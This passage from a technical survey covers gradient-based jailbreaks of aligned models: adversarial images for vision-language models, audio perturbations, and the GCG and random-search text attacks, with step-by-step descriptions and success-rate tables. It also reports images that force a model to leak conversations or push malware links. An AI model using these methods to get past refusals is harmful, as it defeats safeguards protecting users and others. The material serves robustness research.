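Here x is one pixel value, and the sum runs over all the numbers v in the soft tokens. Text attackers can also compute ∂L/∂v, the gradient at the embeddings, but can only use it to estimate the effect of swapping whole tokens. The factor ∂v/∂x gives the effect of a small change in the pixel on the soft tokens, so an image attacker can follow the gradient.

In the earlier example, the loss is (v − 1)² and the vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 2. Both tokens give a loss of 1, so a text attacker cannot get a lower loss. Now suppose the encoder and projection turn a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, into v = 3x. At x = 0.2, v is 0.6 and the loss is 0.16. The gradient for v is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, and v changes three times as fast as x, so the gradient for x is −2.4. The attacker raises x until v reaches 1 and the loss is 0.

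Pixels are discrete too, because an image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. This hardly matters in the example, because rounding x to the nearest level moves v by at most 0.006 and keeps the loss below 0.0001.

### The image attack

Carlini and colleagues reused most of their text experiment, including the Open Assistant conversations, the collection of toxic phrases and the target-prefix loss. They had allowed the text attacks 30 tokens partly to match the image experiment. Each image attack started from random noise and ran PGD, the standard image attack, for up to 500 steps, stopping if it succeeded. They set the perturbation limit so high that it had no practical effect.

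They tested three systems, one of them in two versions:

- MiniGPT-4, with an instruction-tuned language model and with one trained on human feedback.
- LLaVA, which connects CLIP to Vicuna through a single linear layer.
- LLaMA Adapter, which adds visual information inside the language model.

The attack succeeded on 100% of targets for all four models, regardless of the conversation, and changed the images only slightly. Carlini and colleagues measured the changes by ℓ2 distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The mean distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

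A MiniGPT-4 picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 2.51 spread evenly over the picture changes each number by less than 2/255, while image researchers usually allow 8/255. The starting pictures were noise and the results didn't need to look natural, so the small distortions matter only as a sign of how easy the attack was. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but their own distortion figures differ by a factor of only about three to four and a half.

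The attack also worked on requests unrelated to single toxic phrases. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, one model wrote a polite complaint, but with an adversarial image in the input it wrote a page of abuse.

### Did adding vision weaken the refusals?

The contrast between 8% and 100% suggests that text attacks failed on Vicuna because they were weak. But a vision-language model differs slightly from the chat model inside it. Training a model to discuss pictures could erase some of its alignment, and the image attack would then succeed against a less aligned model.

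This may have happened in LLaVA, whose developers continued to train Vicuna along with the projection. Attacking LLaVA also required the smallest image distortion. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested a later LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, Meta's more carefully aligned model. Given an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, it complied with 4% of harmful requests, and they suspected that the vision training had undone some of its safety training.

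MiniGPT-4 is evidence against this explanation. Its developers froze Vicuna's weights and trained only part of the connection between the encoder and the language model. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) point out that without an image, MiniGPT-4 is identical to Vicuna. Its alignment was therefore intact, yet the attack still succeeded on every target.

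A milder version of the objection is still possible even though the weights are frozen. Vicuna learned to refuse from text alone, so any picture gives it a kind of input its alignment training never covered. In tests by Qi and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 with a harmless picture complied with about half of the requests for violent or criminal content. Because that baseline includes a picture, it doesn't show how much of the compliance came from soft tokens and how much from Vicuna's weak alignment.

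More careful alignment did not stop the attack either. Qi and colleagues gave models prompts known to elicit toxic text and measured how often the replies were toxic. An adversarial image raised the rate from 9.2% to 52.3% for LLaVA, which was built on Llama-2-Chat, and from 34.8% to 67.2% for MiniGPT-4. Llama-2-Chat's stronger alignment lowered toxicity with and without the attack, but the attack raised its toxicity rate by more.

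In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images against a much larger set of 30 vision-language models, built on language models with and without safety training. Every attack succeeded on its own target in fewer than 500 steps, and safety training made no clear difference to the time it took. In the nearby attacks, ARCA had scored 53 points lower on Vicuna than on LLaMA, but no comparable gap appeared when the attack could follow a gradient throughout.

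### One picture for every request

The 2023 image attacks could do more than make a model write a short phrase. Qi and colleagues collected 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and used 5,000 PGD steps to find a picture that made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. The optimization included no harmful requests. They then paired this one picture with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each instruction and checked the replies by hand.

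When the picture could be changed without limit, compliance with requests for disinformation rose from 48.9% to 91.1%, and with requests about violence and crime from 50.1% to 84.0%. Neither subject appeared in the 66 sentences. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a frozen language model to a new task by optimizing vectors in its input. A few examples of harmful text were enough to make the model generally harmful.

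Bailey and colleagues instead aimed for exact control. They optimized a picture to make LLaVA answer any request with the same sentence, an invitation to download a file from a malicious website. After they rounded its pixels to whole-number values, the picture worked on all 1,000 test requests, none of which they had used in the optimization. The researchers who built universal triggers had thought this kind of control impossible with a strong language model. Another picture made LLaVA copy the user's conversation into a command that would email it to the attacker.

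They also ran GCG, which was then the strongest text attack, with 32 tokens, the number of vectors they counted for one picture.

| Input | Fixed sentence | Leaked conversation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Picture, limit 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Picture, limit 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Picture, limit 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Picture, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
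| 32 text tokens (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Images were far better than GCG at forcing exact output. GCG often produced the required sentence but added stray words after it, which counted as a failure. For jailbreaks, any reasonable attempt to fulfil the request counted as a success. GCG succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the unlimited image and 92% for the best image.

Bailey and colleagues suspected that the unconstrained image had overfitted, causing the model to produce the target prefix, an affirmative opening, without the harmful answer that should follow.

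Qi and colleagues had made a similar comparison before GCG appeared. Their text attack used AutoPrompt's search to optimize 32 tokens against the same loss as their image attack. It took about 12 times as much computation and still reached a higher loss than an image whose pixels could change by at most 16/255. On requests about violence and crime, the optimized text lowered compliance from 50.1% to 24.0%. Qi and colleagues warned that better discrete search might narrow the gap between text and images, and in Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak test the gap nearly disappeared. The two comparisons differ in model and target, but they suggest that much of the early advantage of images came from weak text search.

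### The conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They thought so because the image attacks had shown that language models were vulnerable to attacks on soft tokens, and the GPT-2 tests had shown that existing text attacks could not find solutions known to exist.

Neither result proves that harmful text inputs exist. The GPT-2 tests did not use an aligned model. The image attack proved that some sequences of vectors make Vicuna produce the forbidden reply, even with its weights frozen and the chat markers fixed, but real text can supply only a tiny fraction of those vectors. In the toy example, the picture reaches a loss of 0 at v = 1, but the vocabulary has no token at that value, and every text has a loss of 1.

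Researchers call this separation between image and text vectors the modality gap. An earlier team found evidence of it when they tried to optimize pictures so that their vectors would lie close to those of a chosen text prompt. The vectors stayed too far away to affect the model's behaviour much, and Bailey and colleagues found the same in informal tests. The vectors in a successful adversarial picture are therefore probably not close to those of any text that a user could type.

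However, a text attack needs only one token sequence that affects the reply as the picture does, even if it doesn't reproduce the picture's vectors, and there are about 10¹³⁵ sequences of 30 tokens. The image attack made it plausible that such a sequence exists by showing that some inputs could still produce the harmful reply after alignment. Because this was plausible but not proven, Carlini and colleagues presented their claim as a conjecture. GCG found such sequences a month later.

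### Pictures as discrete tokens

Some newer models treat pictures more like text. Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, uses an image tokenizer that divides each picture into 1,024 pieces, encodes each piece as a vector, and replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed table called a codebook. The language model then reads both pictures and words as tokens. This replacement has no usable gradient, because a slightly different vector usually has the same nearest entry. If discrete tokens alone protect a model, Chameleon should be as hard to attack through images as through text.

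*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. The researchers trained small networks, called tokenizer shortcuts, to approximate the rounding with a smooth function. One shortcut maps the encoder's vectors straight to embeddings for the language model. The other, the 1-hot shortcut, produces a probability for each entry in the codebook, much as GBDA does for words, and the model receives a blend of embeddings weighted by those probabilities. The researchers ran 500 gradient steps through each shortcut and did not limit how much the picture could change.

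With the shortcuts still in place, the pictures jailbroke the model on 70.0% of 80 harmful requests when made with the embedding shortcut and 71.3% when made with the 1-hot shortcut. When Rando and colleagues put the same pictures through the real tokenizer, those rates fell to 0% and 47.5%. The embedding-shortcut pictures had worked only as vectors that matched no token, as the objection to the conjecture about text would predict.

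GCG, searching over 20 text tokens, succeeded on 63.8%. Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks beat text attacks and need about a third of the computation, but both claims rely on results with the shortcut. GCG would have done better against the model as Meta built it. Rando and colleagues also ran GCG for only 200 steps, or 102,400 queries, which is fewer than half the standard number.

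The 47.5% success rate of the image attack could probably be improved, because the attack is sensitive to its settings. The 1-hot shortcut learned to imitate the tokenizer so well that it gave nearly all the probability to one entry, and the gradients for the others vanished, much as in defensive distillation. Dividing the scores by a temperature spread the probability out. Through the real tokenizer, the success rate was 0% at a temperature of 1, 47.5% at 6 and 0% at 10. The success rate also depended on the target text. With the shortcut in place, it was 13.8% when the target was a single affirmative word and 71.3% when it was an affirmative phrase that repeated the request.

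Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, used a simpler approximation and achieved stronger results on other models. Their attack runs the real rounding on the forward pass, so every successful attack works on the model with its real tokenizer. On the backward pass, it treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing. The same method had already broken thermometer encoding on image classifiers.

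One of their targets, UniTok-MLLM, feeds discrete image tokens to a language model based on Llama 2. Its accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 6.4% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. In separate examples, they forced it to caption ordinary photographs with instructions to transfer money or sell stocks. Unlike the tests on Chameleon, these tested whether the model described pictures correctly, not whether it refused requests, but they show that the discrete tokens did not stop the attacker from controlling the output.

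Image tokens come from a smooth encoder, so a small change to the pixels moves all the encoded vectors at once and can push many of them across a boundary between codebook entries. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked another model, whose tokenizer uses 128 tokens per picture, and found that even unsuccessful attacks changed 125 or 126 of them on average. GCG changes one text token at a time. Typed text does not pass through a smooth encoder, so a text attacker cannot steer all the tokens together in this way.

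Defenders can use the same smoothness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the tokenizer on attacked images while leaving the language model unchanged. With one version of this training, UniTok-MLLM kept 39.4% accuracy under an attack that had previously reduced it to 6.4%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by almost eight points.

The Chameleon pictures that still worked after passing through the real tokenizer are more direct evidence for the conjecture about text than soft tokens are. Each is a sequence of valid tokens that defeats an aligned model. These are still picture tokens, 1,024 per picture, so they show that discrete inputs can break a model's alignment but not that typed text can.

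### Why jailbreak pictures rarely transfer

All of these attacks used the target model's weights. An outsider who wants to attack a commercial chatbot usually has to optimize an input on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial one. Adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers, and GCG's text suffixes transferred to several commercial chatbots, but pictures that jailbreak one vision-language model mostly don't transfer to others.

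Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether image attacks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. A picture optimized on one model failed on the others, even those that shared its vision encoder or language model. A picture optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as attacking a single model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

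Attack images transferred better only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical components and differed only in some of their training data. An image made for one of them raised a score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. When the attackers optimized an image against eight close relatives of the target, transfer was nearly complete for most targets. One model trained in two stages instead of one still resisted the attack.

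Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that vision-language models may be more robust to transferred attacks, but stressed that they had not shown such attacks are impossible. Their experiment also works as a known-solution test, because they had found a working image for every model they attacked directly. For these models, the low transfer rates measure how well an attacker can do without the weights.

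Some harmful effects did transfer in earlier work by Qi and colleagues. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5%. But both systems contain the same frozen language model, Vicuna, and making a model somewhat more toxic is easier than making it carry out a request it would otherwise refuse.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose two networks compute the same function but store their intermediate results differently. Network A stores two numbers and outputs the first, while network B stores the same numbers in reverse order and outputs the second. An attacker who changes the input changes both outputs equally. But if the attacker adds 0.1 to the first stored number in each network, A's output rises by 0.1 and B's doesn't change.

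Gupta and colleagues generalized this to two networks whose stored vectors differ by a random rotation. The best attack on one network's vectors causes, on average, only a small fraction of the same effect in the other:

average size of the effect in the other network ≈ √(2/(πH))

where H is the length of the vectors and an effect of 1 would equal the original. For H = 4,096, the length of the embeddings in the smaller Chameleon, the fraction is about 1.2%. The direction of the effect is also random, so half the time the change pushes the second network the other way.

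A text suffix is an input in the ordinary sense, because every model reads the same words. A picture reaches the language model only after passing through a projection that each developer trains separately, so Gupta and colleagues argue that it acts more like a change to the stored vectors. They tested this in several ways:

- GCG suffixes optimized on two vision-language models transferred to others, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model.
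- Soft prompts, which an attacker optimizes directly as vectors, broke their own target but rarely affected independently developed models.
- The same kind of soft prompt did transfer between versions of one Llama model that had received different further training. Their internal vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for unrelated models.

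The rotation model is much simpler than real networks, and the results of the soft-prompt attacks varied widely from run to run. Gupta and colleagues also studied only models with a separate projection, but Rando and colleagues found equally poor transfer from Chameleon, which has no separate projection. The pictures they made on one Chameleon model did not work on a larger one. On a LLaVA model, the pictures raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while GCG's best suffix raised it to 41.3%.

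### Pictures and sound on newer models

By 2026, attackers could make pictures that leading commercial models misdescribed, without access to the models' weights. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 described elephants when given an altered photograph of a pizza through their ordinary web pages. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested pictures made on one model and used to attack a different one, and reports a much higher average success rate than earlier methods across ten commercial models and fourteen others. It argues that earlier attacks relied too heavily on the last layer of the open model used to make the pictures, so the pictures were fitted too closely to that model.

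These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Bailey and colleagues distinguished pictures that change what a model sees from pictures that carry hidden instructions, and noted that methods for transferring the first kind between models do not simply extend to the second. Different vision encoders probably represent an elephant in similar ways, which gives an attacker a shared target. There may be no similarly shared visual pattern that makes language models comply with a harmful request.

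Refusals can also fail on recent commercial models when the attack includes an image. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of multimodal attacks, tested fixed sets of 1,100 attacks for each strategy. One set succeeded 49% of the time against GPT-5.5, and two sets succeeded 38% and 53% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are for complete multimodal attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of optimized pixels.

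Attackers can exploit audio inputs in the same way as images. A recording is a list of numbers that can be changed by tiny amounts, and in models that take speech directly, the probability of a given reply changes smoothly with those numbers. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both expected audio to become another route for attack.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes such an attack. The attack adds a perturbation δ to a recording and uses gradients to make the model's reply match a chosen target. It optimizes an unrestricted variable and uses a smooth function to map it into the range allowed for δ, so it does not need PGD's clipping step. It can also average the loss over several recordings and target replies, so that one perturbation works on speech it was not made for. *I am bad* (2025) studies audio jailbreaks meant to be hard to notice and to work on many requests,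 and *GRM* (2026) designs gradient-based audio attacks meant to preserve the model's ordinary usefulness.

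## How did greedy coordinate gradient succeed where earlier methods failed?

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break aligned models. A month later, Zou and colleagues published such an attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends 20 tokens to a user's request and changes them one at a time until the model begins to comply. Earlier work had used very similar versions of each part of the method, and Zou and colleagues attribute its success to how they combined the parts.

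### The target phrase

GCG minimizes the target-prefix loss. Zou and colleagues used a target phrase in which the model agrees to help and then repeats the request. If the target were a single affirmative word, the search could reach it without eliciting anything harmful, because the suffix could tell the model to forget the request and do something innocent, and the model would agree to that. This shortcut no longer lowers the loss much when the target also repeats the request.

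### One step of the search

An exhaustive search would test all 640,000 single-token swaps and keep the best. Zou and colleagues found that searches of this kind usually perform well but take far too much computation. GCG approximates the exhaustive search. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at all 20 positions, using HotFlip's lists of zeros with a single 1, known as one-hot lists. This gives one number for every token at every position.
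2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random. For each one, pick a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

As in HotFlip, the estimated change in loss from a swap is the new token's gradient value minus the current token's. In the published algorithm, the candidate with the lowest loss in each batch replaces the current suffix even if the current suffix has a lower loss, so the last suffix of a run may not be the best.

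An invented example follows one step. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and the suffix is "A B", with a loss of 2.3. The gradient is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Position 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

With shortlists of two tokens, the candidates are C and D at position 1, and E and A at position 2. The attack draws three of these four swaps and runs the model on them:

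| Swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, A to C | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Position 1, A to D | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Position 2, B to E | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Position 2, B to A | 1.9 | not drawn |

According to the gradient, C is by far the best choice. HotFlip would have made that swap without testing it, and the loss would have risen from 2.3 to 3.1. GCG tests C, measures a loss of 3.1, and chooses E instead, so the suffix becomes "A E" with a loss of 1.5. It then computes a new gradient for this suffix.

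The ranking is prone to placing poor tokens like C too high, partly because it favours distant tokens. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a distant token can outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction.

### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues, picks one position and tests swaps only there. If it had picked position 1 in the example, it would have tested C and D, kept D with a loss of 2.0, and missed the better swap at position 2. GCG tests the same number of swaps but spreads them over all positions, then makes the one with the lowest exact loss.

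Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect. A rough calculation suggests why. Early in a search, many swaps help. If each of the 20 positions has ten helpful tokens on its shortlist, AutoPrompt can choose among ten helpful swaps in a step, and GCG's 512 random draws contain about 20, so both make progress.

Later on, most positions hold tokens that are hard to improve. Suppose only three positions can still be improved, with ten helpful swaps each. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it has a 15% chance of picking one of the three, and otherwise the step gains nothing. GCG's batch contains at least one of the 30 helpful swaps about 95% of the time, so GCG should keep improving after AutoPrompt has nearly stalled. In the experiments, GCG quickly reached a low loss and kept improving gradually for the rest of the run.

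The comparison's settings may have widened the gap between GCG and AutoPrompt. Both methods used batches of 512 candidates and shortlists of 256 tokens per position. AutoPrompt considers one position at each step, so it has only 256 different swaps to try, and at least half of a full batch would be repeats. GCG draws from 5,120 swaps across all positions, so nearly all of its 512 candidates are different. A longer shortlist for AutoPrompt would have made the comparison more even.

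ARCA also changes one position at a time. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that considered all positions would probably improve on GCG, but they did not test ARCA.

### What a run costs

A standard 500-step run takes 256,000 model evaluations and 500 gradient computations, whereas the image attacks needed only the gradient computations.

Ben-Tov and Sharif timed GCG with its original settings on Gemma-3-12B, an open model Google released in 2025. On one GPU, a run took about 149 minutes on average with a popular implementation and about 60 minutes with their own. Both implementations used the same algorithm and reached about the same final loss, so the difference in speed came from engineering. At these speeds, attacking 100 requests one by one takes between four and ten days on a single GPU. Testers with larger models or smaller budgets have a strong incentive to shorten the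 search.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average, which the model must reproduce exactly. The second has 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. They tested the first 100 items of each part. The 20 optimized tokens were the attacker's whole message for the strings and a suffix to the request for the harmful requests.

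The third test was a search for one suffix that would work on many requests. The search limited the size of each request's gradient so that no single request would dominate, then summed the gradients and losses for up to 25 requests. It started with one request and added the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The finished suffix was then tried on 100 new requests.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Shared suffix, new requests |
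|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ, which optimize blends of tokens or unrounded embeddings, almost never worked. They also had less computation. Zou and colleagues ran 16 searches in parallel for 500 steps, or 8,000 gradient computations if each search took one per step, compared with GCG's 256,000 evaluations. But the smaller budget does not fully explain the gap, because both methods also ranked below GCG when Ben-Tov and Sharif later gave every method the same computation limit.

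The exact-string test is demanding because the model reproduces a 16-token string only if each token is the most probable one in its position. On Vicuna, the average final loss was 2.3 for PEZ, 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical target token had a probability of about 0.10 with PEZ, 0.61 with AutoPrompt and 0.90 with GCG. AutoPrompt came close on many strings but failed on three quarters of the full set.

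On harmful requests, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG against Vicuna, succeeding 95% of the time against GCG's 99%. A search method from 2020 was therefore enough to break this model once it had a suitable target and any harmful reply counted as a success. In June, an attack had succeeded only if it produced a particular toxic phrase. On Vicuna, the choice of target and the way success was judged probably mattered at least as much as the new search method. GCG had a clearer advantage when the output had to match an exact string, and against Llama-2-Chat, which was more carefully aligned.

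Zou and colleagues give another reason why nobody had done this earlier. Previous research on text attacks mostly dealt with classifiers, where the main difficulty was to change the text without changing its true label, since fooling a classifier with meaningless text proves little. A chat model, however, shouldn't produce harmful instructions whatever message it receives, so it has failed even if the message that elicits them is gibberish.

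### What the results settled

The conjecture was correct for these models. Strings of 20 real tokens, which a user could type, made aligned models produce harmful output.

Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on other models. Zou and colleagues report that at least one of several suffixes succeeded for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

The July results don't show how many of the June targets had adversarial inputs, because the tests differed. GCG elicited much longer strings than the one-to-three-token phrases used in June, but its tokens were in an easier position, directly before the marker that closes the user's turn and with no earlier conversation. Still, its 88% success rate on the harder strings makes it very unlikely that the earlier 8% success rate against Vicuna was mostly due to robustness.

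The results on Llama-2 were less clear. GCG failed on 43 of the 100 strings and, when it searched for a separate suffix for each request, on 44 of the 100 requests. Zou and colleagues did not test GCG on problems known to have a solution, so their experiment cannot show whether GCG failed because the search was weak or because the model was robust.

Working suffixes very likely existed for many of the requests on which separate searches failed. In their table, the shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while separate searches, each run in full on a single request, succeeded on only 56%. The two figures may come from different sets of requests, but both sets come from the same benchmark. The shared search also used up to 25 times as much computation per step, and working on many requests at once may have helped it avoid poor solutions that fit only one of them.

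Xu and colleagues later reran GCG on AdvBench requests and measured a 54% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, close to the original 56%. In the same comparison, two newer attacks that build on GCG reached 100%. An adversarial input therefore existed for every request in their test, and GCG failed on some of them because its search did not find one.

Greedy coordinate gradient still fails to produce some exact strings. Cherepanova and Zou ran it on AdvBench strings for 1,000 steps, twice the original number, and measured success rates of 81% for Vicuna and 55% for Llama-2-Chat. These rates are no higher than those of the 500-step runs, so searching longer in the same way seems to gain little. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, the rate was 42%. Nobody has shown whether the strings that the attack failed to produce have 20-token solutions.

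### Sensitivity to settings and luck

GCG has many settings, including the number of steps, the batch size, the lengths of the shortlists and the suffix, the starting string and the target phrase. *Claudini* (2026), which compares a large number of attack algorithms, gives GCG an average score of 4.43 over five test settings and AutoPrompt 9.24, where lower is better. After automatic tuning, GCG scored 3.26, better than several newer variants that had not been tuned, including one that scored 3.43.

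A tester who uses the default settings can therefore underestimate GCG, and a designer who compares a new attack with untuned GCG can overestimate the improvement.

Results also vary from one run to the next. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes made with GCG's default settings on Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request. Most also worked on at least 2% of other requests, but their strength varied widely. If one run fails on a request, another run with a different starting string may therefore succeed.

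### Gibberish and fragile suffixes

GCG's suffixes mostly look like random fragments of words, code and punctuation, because the search optimizes only the probability of the target, not readability. A few contain recognizable phrases. Zou and colleagues found one that was roughly an instruction to begin with an affirmative word, though the search had started from an arbitrary string.

Cherepanova and Zou found that on Llama-2-Chat, gibberish prompts made the target texts more probable than natural prompts did. The search is meant to maximize this probability, so readable text is not the best solution. The gibberish prompts were less random than they look, with lower entropy than random token strings and some words related to the target.

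The attack strings were also fragile. Removing a single token cut the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%. A real attacker may face filters that flag unnatural text or systems that alter it slightly before the model reads it.

### Rates on newer models

In recent tests, GCG succeeded much less often on some newer models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (released in 2025), and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3 while studying models that can stop after fewer layers. The table gives their results for the complete models and those of Xu and colleagues.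 All the rates are for AdvBench requests, but the graders differ.

| Test | Model | Steps | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | not listed | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | not listed | 92% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | not listed | 54% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | Llama-2-7B | 150 | 54% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | Llama-3-8B | 150 | 28% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 200 | 62.6% |
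| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 39.9% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to this kind of attack. They suggest that a larger model's loss is more complex, making its deeper minima harder for the search to find. This would explain why the attack fails even if adversarial suffixes were just as common in the larger models. The three models also come from different developers and were trained differently, so size is not the only difference between them.

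To keep the experiment feasible, Tan and colleagues also used a smaller search budget, with 100 candidates per step instead of 512 and 200 steps instead of 500. This came to 20,000 evaluations, less than 8% of the original number. Against GPT-OSS-20B, this short search succeeded on 12.3% of requests to write harmful code, about three times its 4.0% success rate on AdvBench. Without results from a stronger attack on the same requests, we cannot tell how much of the low AdvBench rate is due to the model's robustness and how much to the search missing inputs that would have worked.

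A shorter search doesn't always lower the success rate. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used 150 steps on Llama 2 and measured 54%, about the same as the original experiment with 500. Under the same conditions, GCG succeeded about half as often on Llama 3, so the newer model is evidently harder for this algorithm. Llama 3 is still vulnerable, though. The strongest search by Chen and colleagues succeeded on almost every request they tried against a chat version of Llama 3 of the same size.

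## Which improvements made automated jailbreaks stronger after 2023?

GCG combined a new way of picking tokens with a new target phrase, and most of the stronger attacks that followed also changed several things at once. Some improved the search, while others made the problem easier by changing the text around the optimized tokens, the string the search starts from, or the reply it aims for. Success on every request shows that the model has adversarial inputs, but not which change made the attack stronger. Testers need to know which changes matter because an evaluation with an excellent search and a poorly chosen target reply can still miss most of the inputs that work.

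### Random search inside a written prompt

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without gradients. They wrote a prompt layout by hand, which consists of a list of rules for the model's answer, the harmful request, and a suffix of 25 tokens. Only the suffix changes during the search, which repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random place in the suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens.
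2. Run the model once on the whole text.
3. Read the log-probability that the reply begins with a chosen word, usually an affirmative one.
4. Keep the change if the log-probability rose, and undo it otherwise.

Each search runs for at most 10,000 iterations, which requires about 4% as many model evaluations as a standard GCG run. The attack can restart up to ten times, but restarts were rarely needed.

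The score is the target-prefix loss for a target of a single token, with the sign reversed:

score(x) = log p(t₁ | a, x, b)

Random changes can be enough because the search keeps each one that helps before looking for the next. Suppose the chosen word starts with a probability of 0.0001, and one random change in 1,000 triples it. Eight such changes would raise the probability to about 0.66, and the search would need about 8,000 tries to find them. Guessing whole suffixes at random would require getting all eight changes at once, which would take about 10²⁴ tries.

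The written layout probably reduces the risk that led Zou and colleagues to avoid single-word targets, because its rules already specify how the reply should continue after the first word.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also started the search on harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones, which they call self-transfer. Finally, they adapted the attack to each model, though not to each request. They had tuned the layout's rules one at a time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the layout failed completely on GPT-4o, even with random search added. They then rewrote it for GPT-4o and split it between the system and user messages, and this version worked on 72% of requests before any search.

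The attack needs only the probabilities of possible first tokens, which OpenAI had offered customers since December 2023. Only the top 20 were visible, but a suitable prompt could usually bring the chosen word into that list. A bigger difficulty was that GPT-4 Turbo's log-probabilities varied across 1,000 identical queries, so the search could keep a useless change or discard a good one by chance.

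### The success rates of 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, as grader, scored the reply 10 out of 10. The table lists the contributions of the layout, the search and self-transfer separately where they reported them.

| Model | Layout alone | Layout and random search | Layout, random search and self-transfer |
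|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not listed | 96% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten layout | 72% | not listed | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |

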